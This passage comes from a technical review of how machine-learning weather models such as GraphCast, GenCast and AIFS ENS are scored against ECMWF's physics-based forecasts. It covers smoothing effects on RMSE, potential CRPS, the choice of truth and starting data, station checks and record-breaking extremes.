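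mean squared error = s² + 1 − 2sr.

A realistic forecast has s = 1, but the error is lowest at s = r. The table shows how much the RMSE falls at different correlations when the forecast is damped from s = 1 to s = r.

| Correlation r | RMSE at full strength (s = 1) | RMSE after damping (s = r) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 11% |
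| 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.95 | 19% |

At a correlation of 0.6, ECMWF's limit for a useful forecast of large weather systems, damping alone reduces error by about as much as the published improvements over HRES. At short lead times, where correlations are above 0.9, damping reduces error by less than 3%, so a 10% improvement there needs another explanation.

### Lower RMSE without a much better forecast

Brenowitz and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, tested how much of a drop in RMSE comes from reduced variability. They trained versions of one network, SFNO, on chains of one to eleven six-hour steps. Longer chains considerably lowered the RMSE of its 850 hPa temperature forecasts.

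They then scored the same versions as lagged ensembles. A lagged ensemble consists of forecasts for the same moment that started at different times, in this case nine runs started 12 hours apart. The CRPS and the RMSE of the ensemble mean improved much less than the RMSE of the single forecasts. The spread of the ensembles fell each time they lengthened the chain. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from the forecasts varying less.

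GraphCast still had lower errors than HRES on most targets after Lam and colleagues applied their blurring filters to both models, but the gap generally narrowed because HRES needed more blurring. Training GraphCast on longer chains still lowered its RMSE after filtering, so blurring did not account for all of that improvement.

A filter is only a partial substitute for an average over possible outcomes. Lam and colleagues fitted a separate filter for each variable and lead time, but each one blurs every place on Earth equally. It smooths the sharp temperature contrast along a coast, which is predictable, as much as a shower whose position is uncertain. It also cannot blur more on days when the forecast is less certain. Lam and colleagues mention the ENS mean as an alternative baseline but did not test it, because ENS had a coarser grid at the time. Their test shows that uniform smoothing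 alone does not explain GraphCast's wins over HRES, but the wins could still come from averaging over possible outcomes rather than from a better model.

### The double penalty

Position errors have the same effect. Suppose a storm drops 10 mm of rain on one grid cell and the forecast puts it in the next cell. The squared error is 100 in each cell, for a total of 200. A forecast with no storm would total 100, and one with 5 mm in each cell would total 50. Meteorologists call this effect the double penalty, because the misplaced storm counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

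The penalty depends on the size of the feature. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical study of learned weather models, represents a weather feature as a wave of amplitude A with ℓ crests around the globe. If the forecast shifts the wave by an angle Δ, measured from the centre of the Earth, then

mean squared error = A² × (1 − cos(ℓΔ)).

A forecast that omits the wave has a mean squared error of A²/2, which is lower than the error of a forecast that shifts the wave by more than a sixth of its wavelength. That threshold is more than 1,300 km for a planetary wave 8,000 km long, but only 33 km for a cluster of storms with a wavelength of 200 km. A forecast that places such a cluster 50 km off has about twice the mean squared error of one that leaves it out.

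The double penalty has long made it hard to show that higher resolution improves physics-based forecasts, because a finer model produces more small features that it can misplace. The same penalty leads networks trained on squared error to smooth away features whose position is uncertain.

Subich and colleagues changed this by altering the training target so that it separately measures, at each spatial scale, whether forecast features have the right strength and whether they line up with the real ones. Weakening a feature then no longer reduces the error. They trained GraphCast further on this target, which took about 26 GPU-days, and tested it on data from 2022.

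The new version produced sharp forecasts. As a lagged ensemble, it had a consistently better CRPS than the original, while the RMSE of the ensemble mean hardly changed. The original's smoothness therefore came mostly from its training target, and removing that smoothness barely harmed the underlying forecast.

### Turning each forecast into a distribution

One way to remove the advantage of smooth forecasts is to convert every single forecast into a probability distribution by the same procedure and then score the distributions. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, do this with a statistical method called EasyUQ. They call the resulting score the potential CRPS. It works as follows:

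1. Take one model, variable, grid point and lead time. A year of forecasts at two per day gives 732 pairs of a forecast and its outcome.
2. Sort the pairs by the forecast value.
3. Choose a threshold, such as 20 °C, and mark each outcome 1 if it was above the threshold and 0 if it was not.
4. Find the probabilities that fit these marks best, under the condition that they never fall as the forecast rises. Where neighbouring marks are in the wrong order, the algorithm replaces them with their average. Marks of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become probabilities of 0, ½, ½, 1, 1.
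5. Repeat this for every threshold. The probabilities for all thresholds together form a complete distribution for each forecast.
6. Calculate the CRPS of each distribution against its outcome and average over all the pairs.

The condition in step 4 makes this an isotonic (order-preserving) regression. Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* and showed that no other order-preserving conversion gives a lower average CRPS on the data used for the fit. This is because the CRPS equals the squared error of the threshold probabilities, summed over all thresholds, and step 4 minimises that error at each one.

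In the rain example, the two models tie after the conversion. It rains half the time after a forecast of 5 mm, and also half the time after the sharp model forecasts either 0 or 10 mm. With enough cases, EasyUQ therefore turns all three forecasts into the same distribution, with equal chances of 0 and 10 mm. Both models then have a CRPS of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 mm.

The potential CRPS depends only on the order of the forecasts, so doubling every forecast, halving its departures from average or adding 3 °C doesn't change it. Gneiting and colleagues demonstrate this with 10,000 simulated cases in which a known weather state determines the probabilities of the outcomes. They derive four forecasts from that state, all containing the same information. In the table, quantile loss is a score suited to forecasts of the 90th percentile, and lower is better for every score.

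| Forecast | RMSE | Mean absolute error | Quantile loss | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weather state itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
| Mean of the possible outcomes | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median of the possible outcomes | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90th percentile of the possible outcomes | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

The mean, the median and the 90th percentile each perform best on the score that suits them, while the potential CRPS is the same for all four forecasts. A developer who knows the score in advance can train a network to produce the forecast that suits it. Developers of physics-based models cannot do this in the same way, because they do not fit the model to a score.

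### GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES on the new score

Gneiting and colleagues applied the method to WeatherBench 2's 2020 forecasts of mean sea level pressure, 2 m temperature and 10 m wind speed, at five lead times from one to ten days. In their main comparison, all the models started from ECMWF's operational analysis and were scored against that same analysis. GraphCast beat both HRES and Pangu-Weather in all 15 combinations of variable and lead time. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES on pressure and wind speed, but HRES beat it on temperature.

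One version of GraphCast had an unfair advantage in this comparison. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, point out that the version that starts from the operational analysis was further trained on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year. The version that starts from ERA5 was trained only on data up to 2019. It also generally beat HRES on pressure and wind, whichever of the two analyses served as truth, but its ranking against HRES on temperature depended on that choice. GraphCast's win on pressure and wind is therefore well supported, but its clear win on temperature comes from the version that was trained on the test year.

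The score does not automatically favour learned models. Gneiting and colleagues also applied it to three-day forecasts of 850 hPa temperature from models in the first WeatherBench (2020). The physics-based models were far ahead on both this score and RMSE.

Gneiting and colleagues also compared the potential CRPS of HRES with the actual CRPS of ENS at each grid point. The two matched closely, with correlations near 1. The potential CRPS was slightly too low (too favourable) at one day and too high at seven and ten days. They had expected errors in both directions. Fitting the distributions to the outcomes lowers the score, but a single run lacks some of the information about the coming weather that an ensemble contains, which raises it. The second effect matters more at longer lead times. Researchers with only an archive of single forecasts can therefore estimate roughly how well an ensemble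 built on the same model would score.

### Limits of the potential CRPS

The main technical objection is that EasyUQ fits its distributions to the same outcomes it then predicts. With only two days in the test, any forecast that happened to put them in the right order would get a perfect score of zero. With 732 cases the effect is much smaller, but it doesn't disappear. Fitting to the test outcomes also means that no forecast, however bad, can score worse than a climatology calculated from them. Walz and colleagues originally used separate periods, fitting the method to HRES forecasts from 2010 to 2016 and applying it to 2017.

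Biegert and colleagues tested how much this matters for Pangu-Weather and HRES. They fitted the distributions to forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and applied them to 2020, using a variant of the score that counts only values beyond a threshold. For the highest and lowest 1% of values, the ranking of the two models stayed largely the same. But both scores worsened by more than the difference between the models, and for one-day pressure forecasts they were about six times as high as before. The scores generally worsened less at less extreme thresholds. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the score, though this test covers only one pair of models.

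The potential CRPS also measures the information in a forecast, not the accuracy of the forecast as issued. A model that is always 10 °C too warm can get a perfect score. This is reasonable for a weather service that corrects such errors, but not for someone who reads the temperature directly from the model. Like the ordinary CRPS, the score doesn't measure whether the forecast wind and pressure are consistent with each other. It also assumes that higher forecasts make higher outcomes more likely and lower ones less likely. This can fail, for instance if higher forecasts come with a much wider range of outcomes, so that very low values also become more likely. Walz and colleagues expect such failures to be minor in practice.

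The conversion removes the advantage that a smooth forecast gains from its smaller departures, but not the advantage it gains from averaging out random variation. Suppose that 60% of the variance of some variable is predictable. With a perfect model, the average of a very large number of runs contains only that predictable part, while a single run also contains random variation, which EasyUQ cannot separate from the predictable part on any given day. If all the variations follow bell curves, the average has a potential CRPS about 21% lower than the single run. The simulation above does not show this effect because none of its four forecasts is a random draw. GraphCast's lead over HRES on the potential CRPS could therefore still come partly from averaging.

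### Other ways to compare single forecasts

Lagged ensembles deal with this problem better because averaging several HRES runs cancels much of their random variation. When Brenowitz and colleagues scored GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES in this way on 2018 weather, the three were almost tied at lead times from two to eight days. For geopotential at 500 hPa, Pangu-Weather often had a lower CRPS than GraphCast, although GraphCast had the lower RMSE. These results may also differ from those of Gneiting and colleagues because the two tests used different variables and years. However, lagged ensembles make the score look too good because some members start later than the nominal forecast.

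*Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) treats the forecasts at neighbouring grid points as members of an ensemble, so a slightly misplaced storm still gets some credit. In its comparison of GraphCast with a 3 km physics-based model over the United States, the ranking depended on the size of the neighbourhood. Biegert and colleagues note that other groups run each model from several slightly altered starting states. This is closest to how weather centres make ensembles, but the result also depends on how the researchers choose the alterations.

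Comparing two ensembles avoids the mismatch between a single run and an average. Gneiting and colleagues argue that training and testing on the same score is much less of a concern in this case, because every strictly proper score rewards a distribution that is as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. In the rain example, a network that always forecast 5 mm would have a CRPS of 5 mm, twice that of an ensemble with half its members at 0 and half at 10 mm. The wins of GenCast, FGN and AIFS ENS over ENS are therefore much stronger evidence of better forecasting than any win over HRES on RMSE.

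## The data used as truth and the data used to start the forecast

How far GenCast, FGN or AIFS ENS leads ENS still depends on which data are treated as the true weather and which are used to start each forecast. Nobody knows the exact temperature and wind everywhere on Earth, so most tests use ECMWF's operational analysis or ERA5 for both. When used as truth, the operational analysis tends to favour ECMWF's forecasts at short lead times, while ERA5 tends to favour learned models.

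### Scoring ECMWF's forecasts against its own analysis

An analysis keeps some of the errors of the short model forecast used to make it. In the earlier example, a single thermometer reads 22 °C, the short forecast is 20 °C and the analysis is 20.5 °C. If the thermometer is exactly right, the forecast is 2 °C too cold, but its error against the analysis is only 0.5 °C. Another model that forecasts 21.5 °C is only 0.5 °C from the truth, yet its error against the analysis is 1 °C, so the worse forecast gets the better score. Where there are no observations to correct the short forecast, the analysis is identical to it, and the forecast's error against the analysis is zero.

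This advantage shrinks as forecast errors grow. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) found that in 2022 the analyses that HRES starts from differed from ERA5 by about 25 m²/s² for geopotential at 500 hPa, or 2.5 m in height. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) reports an RMSE for HRES against ERA5 of 47 m²/s² after one day and 306 after five. If the difference between the analyses is independent of the rest of the error, it makes up about 28% of the squared error after one day and less than 1% after five. These shares are rough because the figures come from different years and grids. *HealDA* adds that the difference probably understates ERA5's true error, since both analyses use the same observations and similar models.

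Lang and Magnusson report that, in ECMWF's scorecard, AIFS ENS can look worse than ENS at early lead times when scored against IFS analyses, but not when scored against surface stations and weather balloons. Both ensembles start from the same perturbed states, so a better start for ENS can't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the IFS produces both the ENS forecasts and the short forecasts used in the analysis. AIFS ENS was also trained partly on IFS analyses, which should have narrowed the gap but evidently did not close it.

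Noise in the observations may also play a part. Random measurement error adds to the squared error of every forecast:

measured RMSE² = true RMSE² + (observation error)².

If two forecasts have true errors of 0.5 and 0.6 °C, the second is 20% worse. Measured against thermometers with a typical error of 1 °C, their errors are 1.12 and 1.17 °C, and the second looks only 4% worse. Thermometer error at the stations could likewise hide a small but real deficit of AIFS ENS, and Lang and Magnusson do not separate the two explanations.

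The American global model GFS also has a home advantage. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether forecast extremes have a realistic physical structure, scored GFS against ERA5 and then against GFS's own analyses. The overall score rose from 26.8 to 30.3, and the score for tropical cyclones rose by 8.6 points. Some of the rise may come from a change in the sample, because the reference also determines which data are scored.

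### Scoring learned models against ERA5

A network trained on ERA5 learns ERA5's errors along with the weather. If ERA5 is always 1 °C too warm in some valley, a good network forecasts the valley 1 °C too warm, and a test against ERA5 doesn't show the error. A physics-based forecast with the correct temperature would appear 1 °C too cold in the same test. Loveday and Hertneky warn that such biases can pass from ERA5 into learned models and go undetected.

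These biases are common near the ground. *Using Conditional Verification to describe Situation-dependant Model Biases for Surface Weather* (Hewson, 2025) points out that the surface biases of operational models also affect ERA5, because ERA5 is produced with a model of this kind. *WeatherReal* (2024), a benchmark built from station reports, finds that reanalyses often diverge substantially from observations of near-surface temperature, wind, precipitation and cloud. The problem is smaller higher in the atmosphere. Google Research considers analyses good estimates of large-scale variables such as geopotential at 500 hPa, but notes larger discrepancies at ground level, especially in mountains.

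*MAUSAM* (2025) compared learned models' forecasts of surface temperature and wind over India for 2022 with several references, including ERA5, HRES and 458 weather stations. Errors were consistently highest against the stations, and at a lead time of 15 days they were about twice as large as those against ERA5. GraphCast's forecasts were closest to ERA5 for the first day and closest to HRES after that, most likely because its developers had fine-tuned it on HRES data. A learned model can therefore score well partly because it is tested against the same kind of data it was trained on.

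### Starting from ERA5

ERA5 also gives a forecast a better starting point than any live forecast can have. It assimilates observations in 12-hour windows, from 21 to 09 UTC and from 09 to 21 UTC, so its state for 00 UTC already includes observations made up to 09 UTC. The operational analysis that starts HRES uses observations from three hours before to three hours after the starting time. A 12-hour forecast from 00 UTC therefore reaches only three hours past the last observations used if it starts from ERA5, but nine hours past them if it starts from the operational analysis.

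At 06 and 18 UTC the ERA5 window also ends three hours after the starting time, so this difference disappears, but WeatherBench 2 starts its forecasts at 00 and 12 UTC, where it remains. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review of 73 papers, that the early evaluations had unequal starts and were not like-for-like tests. According to Gupta and colleagues, different look-aheads can shift a forecast's error curve by 12 hours or more. For comparison, traditional model development took about a decade to gain 24 hours.

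Cheon ran a smaller version of Sonny-ENS on 2019 weather, starting from either ERA5 or the operational analysis, and scored both sets of forecasts against ERA5. After one day, starting from the operational analysis raised the CRPS by 13.9% for geopotential at 500 hPa, 10.4% for temperature at 850 hPa and 8.8% for temperature at 2 m. By day 10, the increase was below 1.5%.

These percentages are as large as many published improvements over ENS. In 2020 the full Sonny-ENS, started from ERA5, had a one-day CRPS for geopotential 10% lower than ENS, and a penalty of 13.9% would more than cancel that. Its 20% lead for temperature at 850 hPa would shrink but not disappear. However, the experiment probably overstates the value of ERA5's extra observations, because the network had trained only on ERA5 states and the operational start already differs from the ERA5 truth at hour zero, even where the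 operational analysis is better.

Comparing two versions of GenCast gives a second estimate. Google DeepMind made one that starts from ERA5 and fine-tuned another on operational analyses, which it also uses as the starting point. The table shows how much lower each version's CRPS was than that of ENS in 2020, calculated from the scores that Cheon lists. A negative number means that ENS was better. ENS starts from operational analyses, and all the forecasts are scored against ERA5.

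| Variable | GenCast's start | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopotential at 500 hPa | ERA5 | 16% | 8% | 7% | 4% |
| Geopotential at 500 hPa | Operational | −3% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Temperature at 850 hPa | ERA5 | 27% | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| Temperature at 850 hPa | Operational | 8% | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| Temperature at 2 m | ERA5 | 47% | 30% | 21% | 9% |
| Temperature at 2 m | Operational | −1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

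GenCast loses most of its lead in 2 m temperature when it no longer starts from ERA5, but keeps more of its lead in temperature at 850 hPa. The change in starting data can't be the only cause, because the gap between the two versions would then close faster as lead time increases. Fine-tuning probably also moved the operational version's typical temperatures near the ground towards those of ECMWF's operational analysis, which counts as error at every lead time when the forecasts are tested against ERA5. With operational data as both start and truth, the operational GenCast led ENS by 4.7% on average in 2023. In live use, its advantage is therefore more likely to be a few per cent than the much larger figures in the ERA5 rows.

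### Each against its own analysis, or all against the same one

The usual remedy is to score each model against the analysis its forecasts start from, as Google Research's *Headline scorecards (2020)* do. Neither learned nor operational models are then penalized for the difference between the two analyses at hour zero. But scoring a model against its own starting analysis favors it, and nothing ensures that both groups benefit equally.

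One of the two truths may also be easier to forecast. For a calibrated forecast whose uncertainty follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected CRPS is σ/√π. If an analysis smooths away a tenth of the unpredictable variation, σ falls by 10%, and so does the CRPS of the best possible forecast, even though no one has forecast the weather any better. The CRPS is a proper score only as long as the truth stays the same. Huracan, a learned system that produces its own analyses from observations, matched or beat ENS on most targets when each system was scored against its own analysis. Gupta and colleagues criticise this evaluation because Huracan's analysis was blurrier, which they calculate can shift the comparison by a day of lead time.

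Scoring all models against a single analysis avoids this but favors the model more closely tied to that analysis. Biegert and colleagues therefore repeated part of their comparison with the IFS analysis in place of ERA5, and stress that both only approximate the true state. A ranking that holds under both is more credible, although the two share many errors. "The ECMWF analysis" can also refer to either of two datasets. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), a paper on a Google model, scores forecasts against HRES-fc0 and notes that ECMWF typically uses another version, with an extra processing step that mainly affects surface temperature. ECMWF also changes its analysis when it upgrades the IFS, as it did in 2026.

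The World Meteorological Organization supports a project that varies both the data used as truth and the data used to start the forecasts. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues describe its first results, from 122 starting dates in 2024, in *WP-MIP* (2026). They score every forecast against the analyses of five centres and give each analysis equal weight. In one set of forecasts, each centre starts from its own analysis, and in the other, every centre starts from ECMWF's.

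When each centre's physics-based model started from that centre's own analysis, ECMWF's had the lowest RMSE for temperature at 500 hPa. The other models all improved when they started from ECMWF's analysis, and the German weather service's model became indistinguishable from ECMWF's. At least for this variable, ECMWF's lead over the German model came from the analysis and not from the forecast step. A learned model that starts from ECMWF's analysis gets the same advantage, regardless of how good its own forecast step is.

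Learned models from the Canadian and American weather services also forecast better when started from ECMWF's analysis, mainly between days three and seven. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues can't yet tell whether the models benefit from the analysis's quality or from its resemblance to their training data, which came from ERA5 and ECMWF analyses. They plan to repeat the test with a German learned model that has never been trained on ECMWF data. Scoring against five analyses reduces the advantage each centre gets from being scored against its own, but it can't remove errors that all five share, for example where none of them has observations.

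### Weather stations as truth

Station reports do not come from a model, but they measure conditions at a single point, while a value on a 0.25° grid represents an area up to 28 km across. To compare the two, researchers usually take a weighted average of the four surrounding grid points (bilinear interpolation), but this cannot restore a ridge or coastline missing from the grid. The measured error therefore includes both forecast error and the mismatch between a point and an area.

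The height difference is the easiest part to correct. Air usually cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of ascent, so a station 300 m below the model's ground should be about 2 °C warmer than the forecast for the grid point. *WeatherNext 3* adjusts for this, as ECMWF does. Wind is harder to correct because it depends on the shape and roughness of the surrounding land.

Researchers often also convert HRES to the learned models' coarser grid before they interpolate. This makes the resolutions equal but removes local detail, which is most useful at stations. Coverage is also uneven, with dense land stations in some rich countries, sparse ones in much of the tropics, and few instruments of any kind over the oceans. An average over stations therefore weights regions differently from an average over the globe.

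Station observations are not fully independent of models either. ECMWF's *Observations and their importance in the verification process* describes a widely used check for faulty instruments, which compares each report with a short-range forecast and can reject those that differ too much. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), a paper on the learned model GEM-2, presents its station scores as independent of reanalysis, but its quality control removes outliers by comparison with ERA5. This can mistake a real local extreme that ERA5 missed for an instrument fault, and deleting it hides an error that the test should find. Data assimilation also uses many station reports, so the forecast's starting state depends on them. The model in *WeatherNext 3* learns from station data, which creates a related problem, so the paper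 scores it only at stations left out of its training.

### Wind in northern Norway

*A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent example of how the ranking can change. It compares 10 m wind speed forecasts from HRES, GraphCast and FourCastNet 3, a learned ensemble model from NVIDIA, at 12 stations among fjords, coasts and mountains. The comparison uses about 367,000 pairs of forecast and observation from 2016 to 2022, at lead times from 6 to 72 hours. The table gives RMSE in m/s.

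| Forecast | Against stations | Against ERA5 at the same places | Against stations, winds of at least 10.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.89 | 1.31 | 6.05 |
| GraphCast | 2.94 | 1.14 | 6.01 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 2.96 | 1.24 | 5.77 |

HRES was best against the stations and worst against ERA5. ERA5 differed from the station winds by 2.71 m/s, nearly as much as the forecasts did. Its coarse grid and bias toward weak winds explain only part of this error, because CARRA1, a regional reanalysis with a 2.5 km grid and a much smaller bias, still differed from the station winds by 2.41 m/s. In this terrain, a close match to ERA5 is therefore weak evidence that a forecast accurately predicts the wind people will experience.

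The differences between the three models are small. To test whether they would hold at other stations, Chen and colleagues resampled the 12 stations 10,000 times. Only HRES's lead over FourCastNet 3 was statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.135 m/s. The interval for its lead over GraphCast was −0.074 to 0.164 m/s. When they kept all 12 stations and resampled blocks of days instead, every difference was significant. So HRES's small lead over GraphCast is well established for these stations, but not for northern Norway as a whole.

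The set-up mostly put HRES at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues used it on a 0.25° grid instead of its native 0.1° grid, and they started both learned models from ERA5 at 00 UTC. That ERA5 state could draw on observations up to 09 UTC, three hours after the valid time of a six-hour forecast. HRES still had the lowest RMSE at every lead time. FourCastNet 3 was also at a disadvantage because the test used a single random member, which has a higher RMSE than an ensemble mean.

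In strong winds the order changed again, and FourCastNet 3 came first. All three models underestimated the wind speed in these cases by about 5 m/s on average. Chen and colleagues selected the cases by observed wind speed, which favours models that tend to forecast stronger winds, and FourCastNet 3 underestimated wind speed the least overall.

### Temperature compared with wind

The result is different for temperature. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) finds that probabilistic machine-learning models forecast record heat better than physics-based models. The scores can still depend on whether ERA5 or HRES-fc0 is used as truth, because the two disagree. According to the study, HRES-fc0 is probably closer to the truth because it has a finer grid and agrees with station observations.

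The study also calculates scores that allow for errors in the data used as truth. It treats the disagreement between ERA5 and HRES-fc0 as random error and estimates what a forecast would have scored against the unknown true weather. This is useful when neither dataset is clearly better, but a single global description of the error can't capture a lasting bias in one valley or along one coast.

AIFS ENS, too, forecasts temperature at stations better than ENS does, but not wind. For wind, a model's resolution may matter more than whether it is learned. Messori and colleagues cite a comparison at Californian stations in which learned models forecast 10 m wind about as well as HRES and GFS, but clearly worse than West-WRF, a regional physics-based model with a much finer grid.

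## Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Record-breaking days are so rare that a model could forecast all of them badly and still have a good yearly average RMSE or CRPS. But these are the days when people most need a warning. One might expect a learned model to fail on them, because it learns its rules from past data and a record lies outside everything in those data for that place and time of year. The equations in a physics-based model are not limited to the range of past data.

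In April 2026, a large test of single forecasts found that HRES still forecast record-breaking weather better than learned models did. By October, studies that used other scores or compared ensembles had mostly found the opposite, at least for temperature. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in case selection and in the data used as truth.

### The records of 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, defined the record for each variable, grid cell and calendar month as the highest value in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, or the lowest for cold. A March temperature can therefore break the heat record even if every July is warmer. Over land outside Antarctica, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. Each is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave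 can account for thousands.

They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, a learned model from a team in Shanghai. Over all land cases, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all three learned models beat it on wind. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had the lowest RMSE for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage at short lead times. The result was the same for 2018. It also held across seasons and climate zones, and when they kept only the largest exceedance in each month at each grid point.

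The learned models' forecasts were mostly too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records, and they forecast fewer records than occurred. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, while HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned models behave as if they had a soft limit near the most extreme value in their training data.

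In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Tandon (2026) reports that Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. In the same article, Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University, who was not involved, says that the three learned models belong to an "older generation" and that newer ones produce ensembles. According to the paper, such ensembles will probably have similar difficulties because they learn from the same ERA5 data, but none were tested. In a May 2026 talk, Zhang and colleagues said that evaluation of such ensembles was ongoing.

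### The forecaster's dilemma

Choosing test cases by their outcome changes which forecasts score well. If a test includes only days with record heat, a model that forecasts extreme heat every day can score very well, because its false alarms are never counted. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated cases. The outcomes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one third of their variance is predictable. The perfect forecast uses all of the predictable part, the climatological forecast gives the same distribution every time, and the "extremist" forecast adds 2.5 to the perfect one in every case. Lower scores are better.

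| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Climatology | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist forecast is by far the worst overall, yet it scores best on the highest 5% of outcomes. This is also true under the CRPS, so replacing single forecasts with ensembles does not remove the problem.

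*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that evaluating forecasts only on record-breaking days can also produce a shortfall that grows with the margin of the record. Suppose that tomorrow's possible temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and that the local record is 40 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, 38 °C. On days when the record falls, the temperature averages about 41 °C, so this forecast is 3 °C too low. On days when the temperature passes 42 °C, it averages 42.7 °C, so the forecast is 4.7 °C too low. GraphCast's forecasts are close to this kind of mean, so its growing shortfall is not in itself evidence of a limit inside the model.

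This argument does not explain why HRES did better. A single run drawn at random from the same bell curve would also average 38 °C on the days when the record fell, because the draw does not depend on how the day turns out. The dilemma is also weakest when the weather is most predictable. Lerch and colleagues found that the perfect forecast scores best even on extreme outcomes if a large enough part of the outcome is predictable. HRES had its largest advantage at short lead times, where forecasts are most accurate, so something else must have contributed.

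Zhang and colleagues recognised the problem and added two kinds of test. In one, they selected cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, instead of cases in which a record occurred. This does not reward exaggeration in the same way, since when a well-calibrated model forecasts 41 °C, the temperature should average 41 °C. HRES still did better, even though this version of GraphCast had trained on the test year, but the set of cases was much smaller.

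The other test uses precision and recall. Precision is the share of forecast records that really occurred, and recall is the share of actual records that the model forecast. A model with muted forecasts will have low recall, so Zhang and colleagues shifted every forecast:

shifted forecast = forecast + gain × standard deviation of the model's forecasts.

They varied the gain from −1.5 to 1.5 and plotted precision against recall. A higher gain catches more records but also produces more false alarms. HRES had higher precision than the learned models at the same recall for all three kinds of record. This is better evidence for HRES than its low RMSE on observed records, because the shift allows for muted forecasts and the test includes false alarms.

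### The same forecasts against two truths

A remaining weakness of the main comparison is that Zhang and colleagues, following common practice, scored the three learned models against ERA5 but HRES against HRES-fc0. Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the 2020 test on a coarser 1.5° grid and scored every model against both datasets. The table gives the RMSE of two-day forecasts on records that occurred in ERA5, in °C for heat and cold and in m/s for wind.

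| Model | Heat, ERA5 as truth | Heat, HRES-fc0 as truth | Cold, ERA5 as truth | Cold, HRES-fc0 as truth | Wind, ERA5 as truth | Wind, HRES-fc0 as truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 2.26 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

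When each model is scored against its own reference data, HRES's error on heat records is 0.87 to 1.42 °C lower than GraphCast's. GraphCast's error is 1.42 to 2.27 °C lower when both are scored against ERA5. The same reversal appears for temperature on ordinary days, so it has little to do with extremes.

Precision and recall for heat records also depend on the dataset used to identify them. With ERA5, 74% of the heat records that GraphCast forecast occurred, compared with 35% for HRES, and GraphCast forecast 34% of the records that occurred, compared with 25% for HRES. With HRES-fc0, HRES forecast 68% of the records that occurred and GraphCast 40%, and the two models had similar precision.

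For temperature, the best evidence in favour of HRES is therefore Zhang and colleagues' comparison with operational learned models, which scored all the forecasts against HRES-fc0. HRES also did better there, although scoring against HRES-fc0 may favour it because both come from the same physics-based model.

The wind result is more robust. HRES had the lowest error on observed wind records at two, five and ten days, whichever dataset was used to select the cases and whichever was used as truth. But HRES also forecasts record winds far more often than GraphCast, with 4,438 records at two days compared with 1,210. ERA5 has 2,676 and HRES-fc0 has 5,096. HRES therefore forecasts too many records relative to ERA5, which helps it in a test on observed records. Relative to HRES-fc0, it forecasts about the right number and GraphCast forecasts far too few. When HRES and a learned model both forecast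 a wind record, the learned model had the lower error against ERA5.

### Scoring the tail without choosing cases

A threshold-weighted score keeps every case but counts only the part of the forecast beyond a threshold t, such as the local record:

twCRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, for z from t to infinity.

F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z. The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y is no higher than z, and 0 otherwise. For cold records, the integral covers the values below the threshold instead. The ordinary CRPS is the same integral over all values.

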